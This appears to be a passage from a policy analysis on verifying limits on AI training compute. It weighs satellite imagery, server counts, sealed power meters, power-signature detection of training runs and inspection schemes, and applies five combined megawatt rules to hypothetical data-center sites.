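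Finding a data center is easier than measuring its power capacity. The estimate of Colossus 2's IT load from its cooling equipment was about 10% below the estimate based on its owner's filing. With an error of that size, an inspector who estimated A's rated IT load from images might get anything from 72 to 88 MW, and could not tell whether it exceeded 75 MW. C, at 160 MW, would clearly exceed that limit. Inspectors can therefore use images to settle clear cases and decide which sites to visit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) accordingly classes satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

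Connection capacity is similarly visible, because new transmission lines and substations take months to build. But images of the grid connection alone would not show turbines like those at B and Colossus, so inspectors would also have to look for generators and gas pipelines.

#### Counting servers

Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could start counting chips immediately, since the method needs no new technology. A 75 MW installation of H100s has about 7,350 eight-chip servers. Five inspectors, each checking one server a minute, would need about 25 hours to count them. They would compare their count with the chip makers' sales records. Even secret government projects have probably had to buy from these companies at some point.

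If the inspectors came every 90 days, D's owner could install its 115 MW of servers the day after a visit and complete more than two thirds of a 10²⁷ FLOP run before the next one. Cameras on the loading doors would reduce the time to detection to days, but they would also record every visitor and delivery, and companies would reasonably worry about who else sees the footage.

#### Sealed meters

Meters are accurate enough for a 75 MW cap. Parshall puts the usual error of the better billing meters at 0.1% to 0.5%. At 75 MW, a 0.5% error is 375 kW, which is small relative to the cap but enough to run about 370 H100s, 23 times the MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips.

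Comparing meters can also reveal unmetered equipment, because all the power entering a site must go to the halls, the cooling or ordinary losses. If the supply meters read 100 MW and these uses account for only 90, something else is drawing the remaining 10 MW. On the California Institute of Technology campus, Parshall found that two meters on either side of a transformer agreed to within about 0.02% of the load, far better than their rating. But one campus with trusted meters is a favorable case, and Parshall's conclusions apply to countries that monitor their own grids.

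How much a power meter reveals depends on how often it takes readings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) identifies training runs by their power swings, which repeat about once a second. With at least two readings a second, the method distinguished at least 96% of training runs from ordinary chatbot work in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1% of samples. It still detected at least 87% of runs over a day under the strongest concealment tested. In small-scale tests, that concealment also required 93–267% more computing to train an equally good model, which would use up much of a site's allowance under a power cap.

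These results come from simulated power data, and other machines with a similar rhythm can also set off the detector. If it works at real sites, an agreement could limit training to 75 MW without limiting chatbot services. Companies would then also be giving inspectors more than a reading of total power. A meter that reported only 15-minute averages would be enough to enforce the cap and would hide the one-second rhythm, although inspectors could still see when a large run started and stopped. Scher and colleagues describe electricity data as less sensitive than most other intelligence, which is fair for monthly totals but less so for two readings a second.

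Baker and colleagues include power meters among their six main approaches to verification because inspectors could add them to existing data centers. They also list unsolved problems, including how to estimate the power that a declared job should use and how to build enclosures that nobody can open unnoticed.

#### Slow averages and hidden sites

A cap on yearly average power reveals a breach far too late. At an average of 120 MW, B would use up its yearly allowance of 657,000 MWh in 228 days. Until then, its owner could say that the site would use less power later in the year. B could have finished a run of 10²⁷ FLOP more than three months before the allowance ran out.

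None of these checks finds a small, undeclared site. Enforcing a 75 MW cap doesn't require finding such sites, because they are legal, but enforcing a chip limit as low as MIRI's does. Parshall considers a run of 10²⁶ FLOP divided among about 130 clusters of 16 chips, each hidden inside one of roughly 235,000 businesses in the United States that could host one. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years, provided that inspectors never miss a cluster at a site they visit. This is feasible, since American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year, but it is far more work than monitoring a few hundred sites visible from space.

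Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues against Plan A that, even with inspections, the parties would have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the classification rules, among other things. The definition of a megawatt is one such rule. If it is vague, two honest governments could each accuse the other of cheating over a site like A.

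### Combining definitions

A combined rule can use one definition to cover what another misses. The table applies five definitions to the same sites. It uses a PUE of 1.25 for every site, so peak computing power is 56 MW at A, 104 MW at B, 36 MW at C, 100 MW at D and 96 MW at E. The table counts E as one facility.

| Combined rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated IT load up to 75 MW, checked by sealed meters | Over | Over | Over | Over | Over |
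| Any rated IT load, if a sealed limiter holds computing to 75 MW | Complies | Must cut 28% | Complies | Must cut 25% | Must cut 22% |
| The same, but only for halls rated up to 100 MW | Complies | Over | Over | Over | Over |
| Installed IT rating up to 75 MW and 30-day site average up to 94 MW | Complies | Over | Complies | Over | Over |
| Contract and metered peak from all sources both up to 75 MW | Over | Over | Over | Over | Over |

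Under the first rule, sealed meters are used to check the rating and do not change which facilities are bound. The rating depends partly on how much outage risk the operator accepts, so an owner could have an engineer certify A's halls at 74 MW instead of 80. If the meters at the hall entrances later read 78 MW, the certified rating is too low.

#### Letting an operator accept a seal

The first rule is harsh on A, whose computers never draw more than 56 MW. The second lets the operator keep the larger halls under a sealed limit like the one suggested for New York. A and C could meet that limit immediately without switching off any servers. B and D would have to cut their peak computing by about a quarter.

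But a seal only delays an owner who is prepared to break it, and the time gained by breaking it depends on the size of the halls. A hall with 75 MW of H100 servers needs about 199 days for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. If A's owner filled its 80 MW of halls and broke the seal, the run would take 186 days, which saves 13 days. C's halls, filled to 160 MW, could finish in 93 days, which saves 106. Either owner would still have to buy and install the extra servers, which a server count should reveal.

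The third rule's 100 MW ceiling addresses this difference. At 100 MW the run would take 149 days, so cheating could save a sealed site at most 50 days. A keeps its exemption, but C loses it. C's owner could regain the exemption by removing enough cooling equipment to bring the halls down to 100 MW, and inspectors could confirm most of the change from satellite images.

#### Limiting present use

The fourth rule limits the servers a site has installed and the power it draws, but not its spare capacity. The 94 MW limit on average site power corresponds to 75 MW of computing. D exceeds both limits, with an average draw close to 125 MW during a month of full operation. A cap on the 30-day average alone would stop D while it runs, but the server count blocks it before the run begins. C complies, but its owner could fill the campus with servers between two inspections.

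#### Staying outside the halls

Under the fifth rule, inspectors read the utility's contract and meter the grid connection and any private supply, without needing access to the computers. Together, these checks catch the same sites as a cap on rated IT load, because the contract catches site C and the meters catch site B. A government that refuses to let foreigners near its AI chips might accept this rule.

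However, facilities could reverse these results more easily than those based on rated IT load. A and C could each comply by signing a smaller contract, at least where the utility's terms allow it. C would then comply while still having 160 MW of halls ready to run. The meters would show a breach within minutes, but nothing would slow the breach itself.

#### A chip count with a power check

None of the five rules stops a site from doing more computing each year as its chips improve. To prevent that, a treaty could limit the number of H100-equivalents at a site and use megawatts to check the number its owner declares. Suppose the limit is 58,800 and an owner declares exactly that many, all in GB200 servers. At 0.66 kW per H100-equivalent, the servers have an installed IT rating of 39 MW and should draw about 31 MW at 80% of that rating.

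If the hall meters read 50 MW, the declaration cannot be right. The unexplained 19 MW could be powering ordinary computers that the owner forgot to list, or about 36,000 more H100-equivalents. Inspectors could not tell which from the meters, but they would have a specific reason to go in and count the hardware.
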